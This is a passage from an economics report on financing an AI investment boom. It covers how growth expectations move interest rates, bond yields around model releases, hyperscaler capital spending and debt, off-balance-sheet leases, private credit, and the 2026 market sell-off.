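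The high rate would hurt borrowers whose incomes do not grow with the boom. The glassworks that earns $12 million a year on $100 million would not be built. Interest on a $300,000 mortgage would rise from $9,000 a year at 3% to $93,000. A government outside the boom that borrowed from the same lenders could not afford such a rate, unlike one whose tax revenue also grew by 30% a year. People who already own long-term bonds would lose too, because the value of a single payment due in ten years falls by 91% when the interest rate rises from 3% to 31%.

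Better banks and markets could not lower this rate, because it comes from people's reluctance to save, not from difficulty in moving their savings to firms.

### Inferring investors' expectations from interest rates

The same reasoning can be used to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, do this for explosive growth and human extinction caused by AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die, so either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates. In the formula, a higher risk of extinction works like a higher ρ. Share prices are a worse guide, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

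In the online post that led to the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either investors thought such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The inference works only if expected growth raises interest rates, and older evidence for this is weak. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) describes a study of long-run data from many countries that found little support for growth as the main cause of changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that most earlier studies measured real rates badly because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. On these measures, higher expected growth is associated with higher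 long-term real rates. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and growth in that time varied by a few percentage points, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of 30% growth.

Wachter and Wachter report that 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, that yield corresponds to growth of 1.7% a year. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations.

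A yield of 2.7% is strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but they may still give it a modest chance. Suppose a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years normally yields 3% a year, and investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year after ten years. If it does, bondholders will be so rich by the time they are paid that the money will be worth almost nothing to them, so this possibility lowers the bond's price today by about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield only to 3.4%, whereas a 50% chance would raise it to 5.4%.

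Uncertainty also pushes the other way, because people save more when they fear that things could go badly. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that allows for this:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

where V is the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and people are sure of 5% growth, the interest rate is 11%. If growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the same average, V is 0.04 and the rate drops to 3%. AI that might make people much richer or much poorer could therefore leave interest rates about where they are.

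The rule also assumes that richer people get less out of an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". A model by the economist Philip Trammell, which Chow and colleagues cite, shows one way this could matter. If AI keeps bringing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however much they already consume, and they have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how much they have compared with others.

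Markets may also be slow to reflect such beliefs. A single investor who expects explosive growth can borrow and spend more, but interest rates would move noticeably only if millions of people did so.

The objection with the largest consequences is that the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who get rich from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarized in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, widens from 6% to more than 20%. Government borrowing would then be very cheap, but an AI company that sold shares would have to offer investors an expected return of at least 20% a year.

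### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 10 basis points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen if investors took the releases as news of faster growth.

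Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and checked how often yields changed as much as they did around the releases. After they adjusted for testing many bonds, the probability of such a result by chance was 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13% for a window of 30.

They also sorted the releases by whether the predicted arrival date of general AI moved closer on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It did around 17 of the releases, and yields fell mainly around these. For these 17, the probability of a chance result was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Around the other 13 releases, yields did not clearly rise or fall.

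These results hold after controlling for economic news and comparing the release dates with other kinds of dates, such as central bank meetings, but they are somewhat fragile. More than half of the release dates fell in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. Leaving out two or three well-chosen releases also makes the result statistically insignificant.

Under a literal reading of the Ramsey rule with γ at 2, these movements imply that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. That is strange, because the largest falls came when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster. A lower risk of extinction could also explain the fall, but faster progress would be an odd reason to expect lower risk.

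Maresca's explanation fits better, since news that favors shareholders could leave buyers of safe bonds expecting less. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some indirect support. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This is consistent with investors thinking that downloadable models spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

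A third explanation is that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* uses official budget estimates to show how. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but spends only $43 billion less on programs such as pensions. Faster growth has the opposite effect, and an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. The gain depends on Congress not giving away the extra revenue in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Wachter and Wachter make a similar argument and estimate that a lower risk of default could offset 20–40 basis points of any rise in the safe rate.

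Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against the fiscal explanation. Their data don't show which of the remaining explanations is correct. Whatever the explanation, a change of a tenth of a percentage point makes almost no difference to what AI companies pay for capital.

### What capital spending implies about productivity

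Companies' investment plans are also evidence about expectations. Wachter and Wachter use the plans of the five largest technology firms to work out how much more productive AI capital would have to become for the spending to pay off.

The firms invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced equipment that wore out, at 25% a year, so the existing capital was worth $620 billion. In their model, if productivity multiplies by m, firms want m times as much capital. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they therefore invest

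620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] billion dollars

The three terms in brackets represent spending on replacing old equipment in the first year, on expansion, and on replacing the larger stock for three years. Actual and projected investment for these years totals $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7.

The model allows for further booms of the same size after 2027. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030, because uncertainty is greatest at that probability. This produces three scenarios.

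| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the singularity scenario adds an average of about eight percentage points a year to growth over 2024–2030. Current investment therefore suggests that managers expect a great deal from AI, but not explosive growth this decade.

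For later years, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. Large US companies pay dividends of about 1.1% of their share price. If investors require a real return of roughly 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% annual chance of a boom would produce that much growth in the AI sector. This is the weakest step, because it uses the dividends of the whole stock market to measure the growth of one sector.

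The effect on interest rates is surprisingly small. Wachter and Wachter consider a typical, moderately risk-averse investor in an economy where AI produces nearly everything. Expected consumption growth is then about 3.7 percentage points a year higher than without AI, and the return investors require on shares rises by the same amount, as the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 would predict. But the safe rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%. The rest of the increase, about three points, is a rise in the equity premium.

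The split comes from uncertainty about when a boom will arrive. Most years have no boom, and people want safe assets for those years, which holds the safe rate down. Shares do best in a boom, when everyone is richer and needs the money least, so investors hold them only for a higher average return. The three-point rise also takes time. While AI still produces 39% of output, as in the singularity scenario, the premium is only about 0.6 points higher than without AI.

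The estimate of 2.7 assumes that AI firms can raise any amount at a constant real return of 15% throughout the boom, so the cost of capital drops out of the calculation. If the required return had risen from 15% to 20%, the same investment would imply that firms expect productivity to multiply by about 3.2. The model would also underestimate the optimism of firms that cannot raise all the money they want. It therefore cannot show whether finance is holding AI investment back, and if it is, 2.7 is too low.

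Managers may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the boom to the late 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Firms may invest too much in total if each expects to win the same customers. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm separately, assuming it expects to be the only survivor, the required increase ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. In slides from May 2026, they write that the investment will be "the largest capital misallocation in history" if the boom does not come.

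### How optimistic valuations could leave lasting capital

Investment that disappoints shareholders can still be useful afterwards, as Britain's railways were. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, uses a model to ask when capital from an AI boom would survive a fall in share prices. The boom goes through four stages:

1. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital and bid up its price.
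2. Firms invest more because new capital is worth more than it costs to build. Competition for funds raises the interest rate.
3. AI takes over tasks that people used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do.
4. The extra saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to maintain the larger capital stock even after investors lose their illusions.

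In the long run, the interest rate in this model is

r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the interest rate is 3%. If wealth then triples, it falls to 2%. This is how AI can raise interest rates during the boom and lower them later.

The economy has two stable outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a lot, and a threshold between them. Investors with accurate beliefs would never take it across the threshold, because at the start there is too little capital to bring the interest rate down. Optimism can do it, but only if it lasts long enough. As disappointing results come in, the extra return that investors expect shrinks from its starting value x to

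x ÷ (1 + ht)

after t years, where h measures how quickly they learn. With an initial error of four percentage points and an h of 0.5, the error halves in two years and falls to one point in six. If the economy crosses the threshold first, share prices fall but the capital stays. Otherwise prices crash, owners stop replacing equipment, and the economy slowly returns to where it began.

The saving for the first wave comes from the owners, who have to consume less while the boom lasts. Rising share prices make them richer on paper but do not free labor or materials for building. The owners also bear the losses when prices fall. Workers in the model own no shares, and their wages never drop below the starting level, even if the boom fails.

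Caballero does not fit the model to data, so the model shows only that such an outcome is possible. It also leaves out borrowing. A company that has borrowed to build data centers can go bankrupt when valuations fall, which might spread losses to lenders and end the boom sooner.

British railway spending kept rising after share prices fell because shareholders had already promised the money. In Caballero's model, investment falls as soon as valuations do, so firm commitments could make an actual boom last longer than the model allows. Railway track also lasts for decades, while AI equipment loses its value much faster. At the 25% annual depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume, owners who stopped replacing their AI equipment would have less than a third of it left after four years, so an AI boom would need continuing investment to leave much behind.

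### Saving at home and abroad

These models differ on whether AI would raise or lower the safe interest rate, but in all of them AI companies have to offer investors a higher return during a boom. The increase comes through the safe rate in the simple Ramsey rule and entirely through the equity premium in Maresca's 2026 model.

Interest rates can rise even when people want to save more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that when AI arrives, each household will control a share of the automated labor based on its wealth. People then compete to be rich by that date and accept a lower return from productive capital. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

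In Caballero's model, as with British mill owners, the extra saving comes only after the profits. Until then, someone has to consume less or give up other investments to fund the boom.

A single country can borrow the saving it needs from abroad. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors around the world will supply as much capital as AI firms want at a fixed return. This assumption is most realistic when the boom is small compared with world saving and other countries have few good projects of their own, as when Dutch savers lent to Britain in the eighteenth century. If people everywhere expect AI to make them richer, the Ramsey rule applies to foreign savers too.

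World saving is about $30 trillion a year, about two thirds of which only replaces worn-out capital. The $755 billion that the five firms were forecast to invest in 2026 is about 2.5% of the total. The singularity scenario would need about $3.2 trillion a year after 2030, or 11% of today's saving. Lenders could supply that much by moving money out of other uses, which would leave somewhat less for home buyers and governments. GATE's optimal AI investment would take almost nine tenths of the world's saving, and no country could solve that shortage by borrowing.

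## How AI data centers are financed in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending on AI data centers. Investors call these five American technology companies hyperscalers. For years they paid for most of their data centers out of profits, much as British mill owners paid for their mills. By 2026 several of them were spending more cash than they earned, and the five were on course to borrow about $300 billion that year through bonds. They had also agreed to rent data centers that other investors would own, and much of that obligation did not yet appear in their accounts.

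### What the hyperscalers spend

The table gives each company's capital spending in billions of dollars. The figures for 2022–2025, the estimates for 2027 and Oracle's 2026 figure come from Wachter and Wachter, as do the US GDP and private investment totals used to calculate the shares. The other 2026 figures are the companies' guidance from October, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026).

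| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | about 795 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 14.5% | 19.2% |

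The $755 billion forecast for 2026 that Wachter and Wachter used in June is out of date because Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans. In the third quarter, the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion, close to the $985 billion total of Wachter and Wachter's estimates for them.

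The percentages are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with American totals. They also include spending on things other than data centers, such as the robots and satellites in Amazon's $220 billion (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But they leave out the AI developer xAI and four smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, which together invested about $38 billion in 2025.

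Most of the money spent on AI data centers buys equipment. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for servers and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for buildings, and $0.4 billion for the power connection. Alphabet's spending has a similar split. In the third quarter, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% went to data centers, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. Lenders can therefore safely make much longer loans for buildings than for servers.

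### Comparison with earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that if developers build every data center they have announced or planned in the United States, capacity will grow by as much as 200 gigawatts by 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. That is about 2.8% of GDP a year, more than in any of the American booms he compares it with.

| US investment boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
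| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization that serves central banks, gives a much less dramatic comparison. Its January 2026 bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), puts US spending on data centers at 0.5% of GDP, or about 1% including factories for chips and other electronics. By its measure, the AI boom is half as large as the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large.

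The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Aldasoro and colleagues start from the US Census Bureau's figures for data center construction and assume that the equipment costs three times as much as the buildings. Their estimate excludes Amazon's warehouses and everything the hyperscalers build abroad. Their data also stop in mid-2025, before the hyperscalers doubled their spending. Wachter and Wachter count all of the five companies' investment worldwide, including plans for 2026 and 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% is a projection, and some of the announced projects may never get power or customers.

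The BIS bulletin cites forecasts that yearly US spending on data centers would rise by $100–225 billion over five years. But the four largest hyperscalers now plan to spend about $370 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, some of it outside the United States.

Averages over many years also make earlier booms look smaller than they were at their peak. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP, almost twice Van Nieuwerburgh's average. AI spending in 2026 is probably above that peak, even excluding spending abroad, but it is far below the 7.3% of GDP that Britain put into railways in 1847.

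The effect of AI investment on growth is hard to measure. Wachter and Wachter report that it accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025, while Van Nieuwerburgh credits it with essentially all the growth in the final quarter. Growth in one quarter can be very small, which makes any single contribution look large. Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that such figures may be too high because some of the equipment is imported. In the six earlier booms they examined, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average once the boom ended, and they found little sign that growth was faster in the following years than during the boom.

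### Cash flow and bonds

A company's free cash flow is the cash its business brings in minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell something or run down its savings. Amazon's business brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, 29% more than in the year before. Its free cash flow still fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, because its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

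Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and stocked up on chips to sell to customers. Fitzgerald finds that the combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. As a group, they still earned enough that year to cover all their capital spending. But one company's surplus does not fund another's spending, and the quarterly figures were falling fast.

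The companies turned first to the bond market. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them with maturities of more than five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected them to borrow $250 billion in 2026. They had already borrowed $296 billion by early November, and Goldman now expects another $440 billion in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion in the whole of 2026, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

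Three hundred billion dollars is nearly two fifths of what the five companies plan to invest in 2026. Debt probably pays for a smaller share of that investment, since companies also issue bonds to repay old ones.

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) breaks down the borrowing by company. He runs bond portfolios at the fund manager Invesco and may own some of this debt. He puts Amazon's borrowing at about $99 billion, Alphabet's at $80 billion, and Meta's and Oracle's at $25 billion each. He also writes that Microsoft has issued no debt this year, but MarketWatch lists Microsoft among the companies that borrowed $67 billion after late October. Brill's figures total $229 billion, which equals Goldman's count without that $67 billion, so they are probably a month out of date.

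Brill considers the debt manageable. He calculates that since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. This comparison makes companies that own many computer chips look financially stronger than they are, because earnings before depreciation exclude the cost of servers wearing out. For a server that lasts six years, that cost is about a sixth of its price each year. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029.

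Oracle is in the weakest position of the five. Its capital spending rose from $8.5 billion in the summer quarter of 2025 to $28.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, and its debt has reached $125 billion. It also has less cash and a lower credit rating than its rivals, according to 凤凰网科技's report on its results, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

### Leases and customers' money

A company can also get a data center by promising to rent one that somebody else builds. Lenders will usually provide the landlord with the money for construction because they trust the tenant. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support borrowing on this scale by themselves, so they often get their computing power from a hyperscaler, whose credit rating supports the borrowing.

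Under American accounting rules, a lease usually appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it starts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have committed to about $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. These commitments are growing quickly. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion nine months later, according to Wachter and Wachter.

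Alphabet had $152 billion of such leases and similar obligations at the end of September 2026. It had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for the year. Some of this will pay for chips that it plans to sell to others, and the payments are spread over several years. Still, a company with such contracts cannot easily stop spending when its share price falls. Similar commitments kept British railway investment rising for two years after railway shares peaked.

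Oracle also limits its own borrowing by having some customers pay in advance and others bring their own chips. It plans capital spending of $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027, less than the $105 billion in the table, but expects to put up no more than $70 billion in cash. In the summer of 2026, it signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that require no further capital from it, according to 龙's account of its September earnings call, *甲骨文电话会*. Its customers then have to raise the money.

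### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperscalers increasingly use a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own a data center and borrow against it. In the usual arrangement, according to the BIS, several investors put in some capital, and the vehicle borrows the rest from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions. The hyperscaler keeps a minority stake, rents the data center for years and often guarantees part of its value. The rent pays the interest, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

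The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana with a planned capacity of about two gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh describes its financing in detail. Meta owned the whole project, then sold 80% to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, called Beignet, sold outside investors $27 billion of bonds that run until 2049, at a yield of 6.58%. This was the largest single issue of highly rated corporate debt in American history. The project is worth about $30 billion, so lenders have put up roughly 90% of the money, whereas Meta's own balance sheet was only 25% debt.

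Meta will be the only tenant. It has agreed to five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, but it can leave all or part of the campus whenever a lease ends. Lenders who will not be repaid until 2049 would not normally accept a tenant that could leave after four years, so Meta gave them a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the joint venture puts the property up for sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

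Meta probably has to buy the chips itself, because the project's $30 billion is close to the cost of the buildings and power alone. At Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs, a two-gigawatt campus would cost about $26 billion for buildings and power, or $82 billion including computing equipment. If the chips become obsolete sooner than expected, Meta's shareholders would bear that loss directly.

If the campus fell in value, the lenders would still receive their interest as long as Meta stayed and paid rent. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion and the best offer for the campus is $12 billion. Meta would owe the other $8 billion. Blue Owl and Meta, as owners, would lose whatever they had hoped to make above the minimum. They have only about $3 billion in the project, so a 10% fall in its value would wipe out their stake on paper.

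The lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay what it owes. That looks unlikely today, since the rating agency Standard & Poor's rates Beignet's bonds just one notch below Meta's own. But Meta would most likely want to leave if demand for AI collapsed. Few others would then want a data center of this size, so the lenders would depend on Meta's guarantee when Meta's own finances might be much weaker.

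Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet pays at least one percentage point more interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta bears this cost through higher rent. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee counts as a liability yet, although Meta is certain to owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this protects Meta's credit rating and lets it keep the high share price of a software company. He considers that benefit far larger than the extra interest but doesn't calculate it, and it depends partly on shareholders overlooking obligations that Moody's and others have already pointed out. Meta also gains the right to leave every four years, which has some value because nobody knows what kind of data center AI will need in the 2030s.

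By October 2026 Meta had a second project of this kind in Texas. Fitzgerald puts their combined expected cost at $41 billion.

How fast chips lose value is uncertain. Oracle reported in September that when customers' contracts for AI chips ended that summer, it renewed or resold every one at a price 20% higher than before, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. These prices are higher than Wachter and Wachter's assumption of 25% yearly depreciation would suggest. But computing power was scarce in 2026, and a shortage raises the price of even old equipment. Oracle's results therefore can't be used to determine what a four-year-old chip would earn after the shortage ended.

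### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make without going through a bank or a public bond market. The funds negotiate the terms with each borrower and usually hold the loan until it is repaid. They can therefore accept risks that ordinary bond investors avoid, such as lending to a half-built data center that does not yet have power. The funds managed about $100 billion in 2010 and more than $2.2 trillion by the start of 2026.

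Aldasoro and colleagues used a database of private credit loans to compare AI companies with other borrowers. They found that outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. Their definition of an AI company is broad and includes firms that work in data analysis and cloud software.

| Average private credit loan | AI companies | Other companies |
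|---|---|---|
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Time to repayment | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share with collateral | 46% | 48% |
| Interest above a benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |

Apart from their size, loans to AI companies are almost the same as loans to other companies. Lenders were treating AI companies as ordinary borrowers, while shareholders were valuing them as if they would earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. But both groups could be right, because a lender gets the same interest however well a company does. A small chance of enormous profits therefore raises the value of the company's shares without making its loans safer.

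Private credit has so far played a smaller part than forecasters expected. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers would need about $2.9 trillion of investment in 2025–2028, with about $800 billion coming from private credit and only about $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds. The hyperscalers sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026.

AI companies may now be starting to rely more on private credit. Bank of America expects them to raise about $685 billion in credit markets in 2027, roughly $160 billion (31%) more than in 2026, with nearly all of the increase coming from private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues had projected that total private loans to AI companies would reach $300–600 billion by 2030. If Bank of America is right, these loans could reach that range much sooner.

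Some lenders have begun to accept chips as collateral. Van Nieuwerburgh compares these deals with aircraft leasing, in which the lender can take back the plane if the airline stops paying. But an airliner keeps much of its value for decades, while a new generation of chips can make the old one much less attractive within a few years.

### Share sales and circular deals

Hyperscalers have raised little by selling new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI share prices were too volatile for this and that new shares would dilute existing owners' claim on profits. AI developers are less able to avoid selling shares because they lack the steady profits that lenders look for.

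On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The shares sold in the offering made up only about 5% of the company. *Fortune* reported that the share price fell below the offer price within a week but was about 45% above it by December 4.

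An offering like this can bring in new money for investment, unlike most trading in Dutch East India Company shares. The amount is about a tenth of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so part of whatever it raises is likely to go to data centers as rent.

Some of that rent will go to companies that own part of Anthropic, such as Amazon. Anthropic has committed to use five gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's own chips, which Wachter and Wachter cite as one reason to expect Amazon's investment to rise in 2027. Amazon's reported profit also rises when Anthropic's value goes up. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its stake.

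Financial writers call such arrangements circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company's revenue goes up by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. The company might then borrow against this revenue to build more servers. If the developer later fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer, and still has to repay the debt.

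Circular deals can also make sense. A supplier often knows more about a customer's prospects than a bank does. British cotton spinners, for example, relied on credit from the merchants who sold them cotton. The danger depends on how much the developer earns from customers with no stake in the deal. Cloud companies' revenue figures do not show whether the developer paid them from these earnings or from money that they or other investors put in.

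### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Investors were already worried about AI spending when the hyperscalers published their results in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, the company's worst day ever, erasing about $500 billion of market value. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) notes that Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but that investors were also concerned about slower growth in search. Amazon's shares dropped 7% in late trading the same day. Microsoft's had risen about 4% after it reported that cloud revenue was up 48%. Investors were thus judging the companies separately rather than simply punishing heavy spending.

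The wider fall came a week later, on November 5, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress. The US stock market lost more value that day than on any previous day. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors doubted the returns on AI spending, worried about how companies would finance it, and feared that the Democrats would slow data center construction. Shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

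Property investors had less protection than they may have expected. Companies that own and rent out data centers used to be a fairly safe investment. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that their shares once moved about half as much as the overall stock market, but by 2025 they moved about as much as the market.

Bond investors had been asking for more compensation for some time. On the day of the November sell-off, highly rated AI bonds paid a spread of 148 basis points over US government bonds, compared with 77 for other companies with good ratings. On $10 billion of debt, that 71-point difference costs $71 million a year. Some of the difference may reflect the long life of the hyperscalers' bonds, since lenders usually ask for a higher spread on longer loans. MarketWatch also attributes it to the large volume of new debt. AI companies made up 5.1% of the main index of highly rated corporate bonds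 in late October, up from 2.7% at the start of 2025. Many funds do not want to hold too much of one industry's debt.

Lenders have also become stricter about terms. According to Brill, they prefer finished data centers and want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral. They seemed to treat AI companies differently from other borrowers, since spreads in the broader market stayed below 80 basis points through November.

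### Hidden borrowing and central banks

Central banks worry most about obligations that are hard to see. The BIS calls special purpose vehicles and long leases "shadow borrowing" because they commit a company to fixed payments, much as debt does. Meta's reported debt, for example, leaves out the $27 billion that its rent and guarantee support. Banks are also exposed because they provide credit lines to the vehicles. If a vehicle cannot replace a loan that comes due, it may draw on the bank or call on the hyperscaler's guarantee, which could spread trouble at one data center to lenders who thought they had little exposure to AI.

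The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, repeated this warning with larger numbers. It puts the big technology companies' potential financial exposure to AI at more than $4 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). That is roughly ten times the value of the bonds the hyperscalers will have issued in 2025 and 2026. The Bank also thinks complex, circular and opaque financing has made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The Bank still considered share prices high by some measures, even after they fell in the autumn.

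So far these are only warnings about how losses could spread. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI loans made up about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending, and that four fifths of funds had none. They judged the risk to financial stability to be moderate. But their data predate most of the borrowing in 2026, and the loans could be concentrated in a few large funds.

Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some lenders now make data center mortgages to sell them, as American mortgage lenders did before the 2008 financial crisis. A lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Van Nieuwerburgh does not think that AI borrowing already threatens the financial system as earlier credit booms did. But no data source connects the companies that use computing power with everyone who has lent against it, and many of the commitments will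 appear in company accounts only when the leases begin, which for Hyperion will be in 2029.

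## Whether finance is limiting the AI buildout

In the autumn of 2026, several smaller builders of AI data centers could not raise the money they wanted. Meanwhile, the hyperscalers raised tens of billions of dollars and increased their spending plans. Many of the projects short of money also lacked customers, chips or electricity, so it is hard to tell whether finance was the binding constraint.

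### Builders that ran short of money

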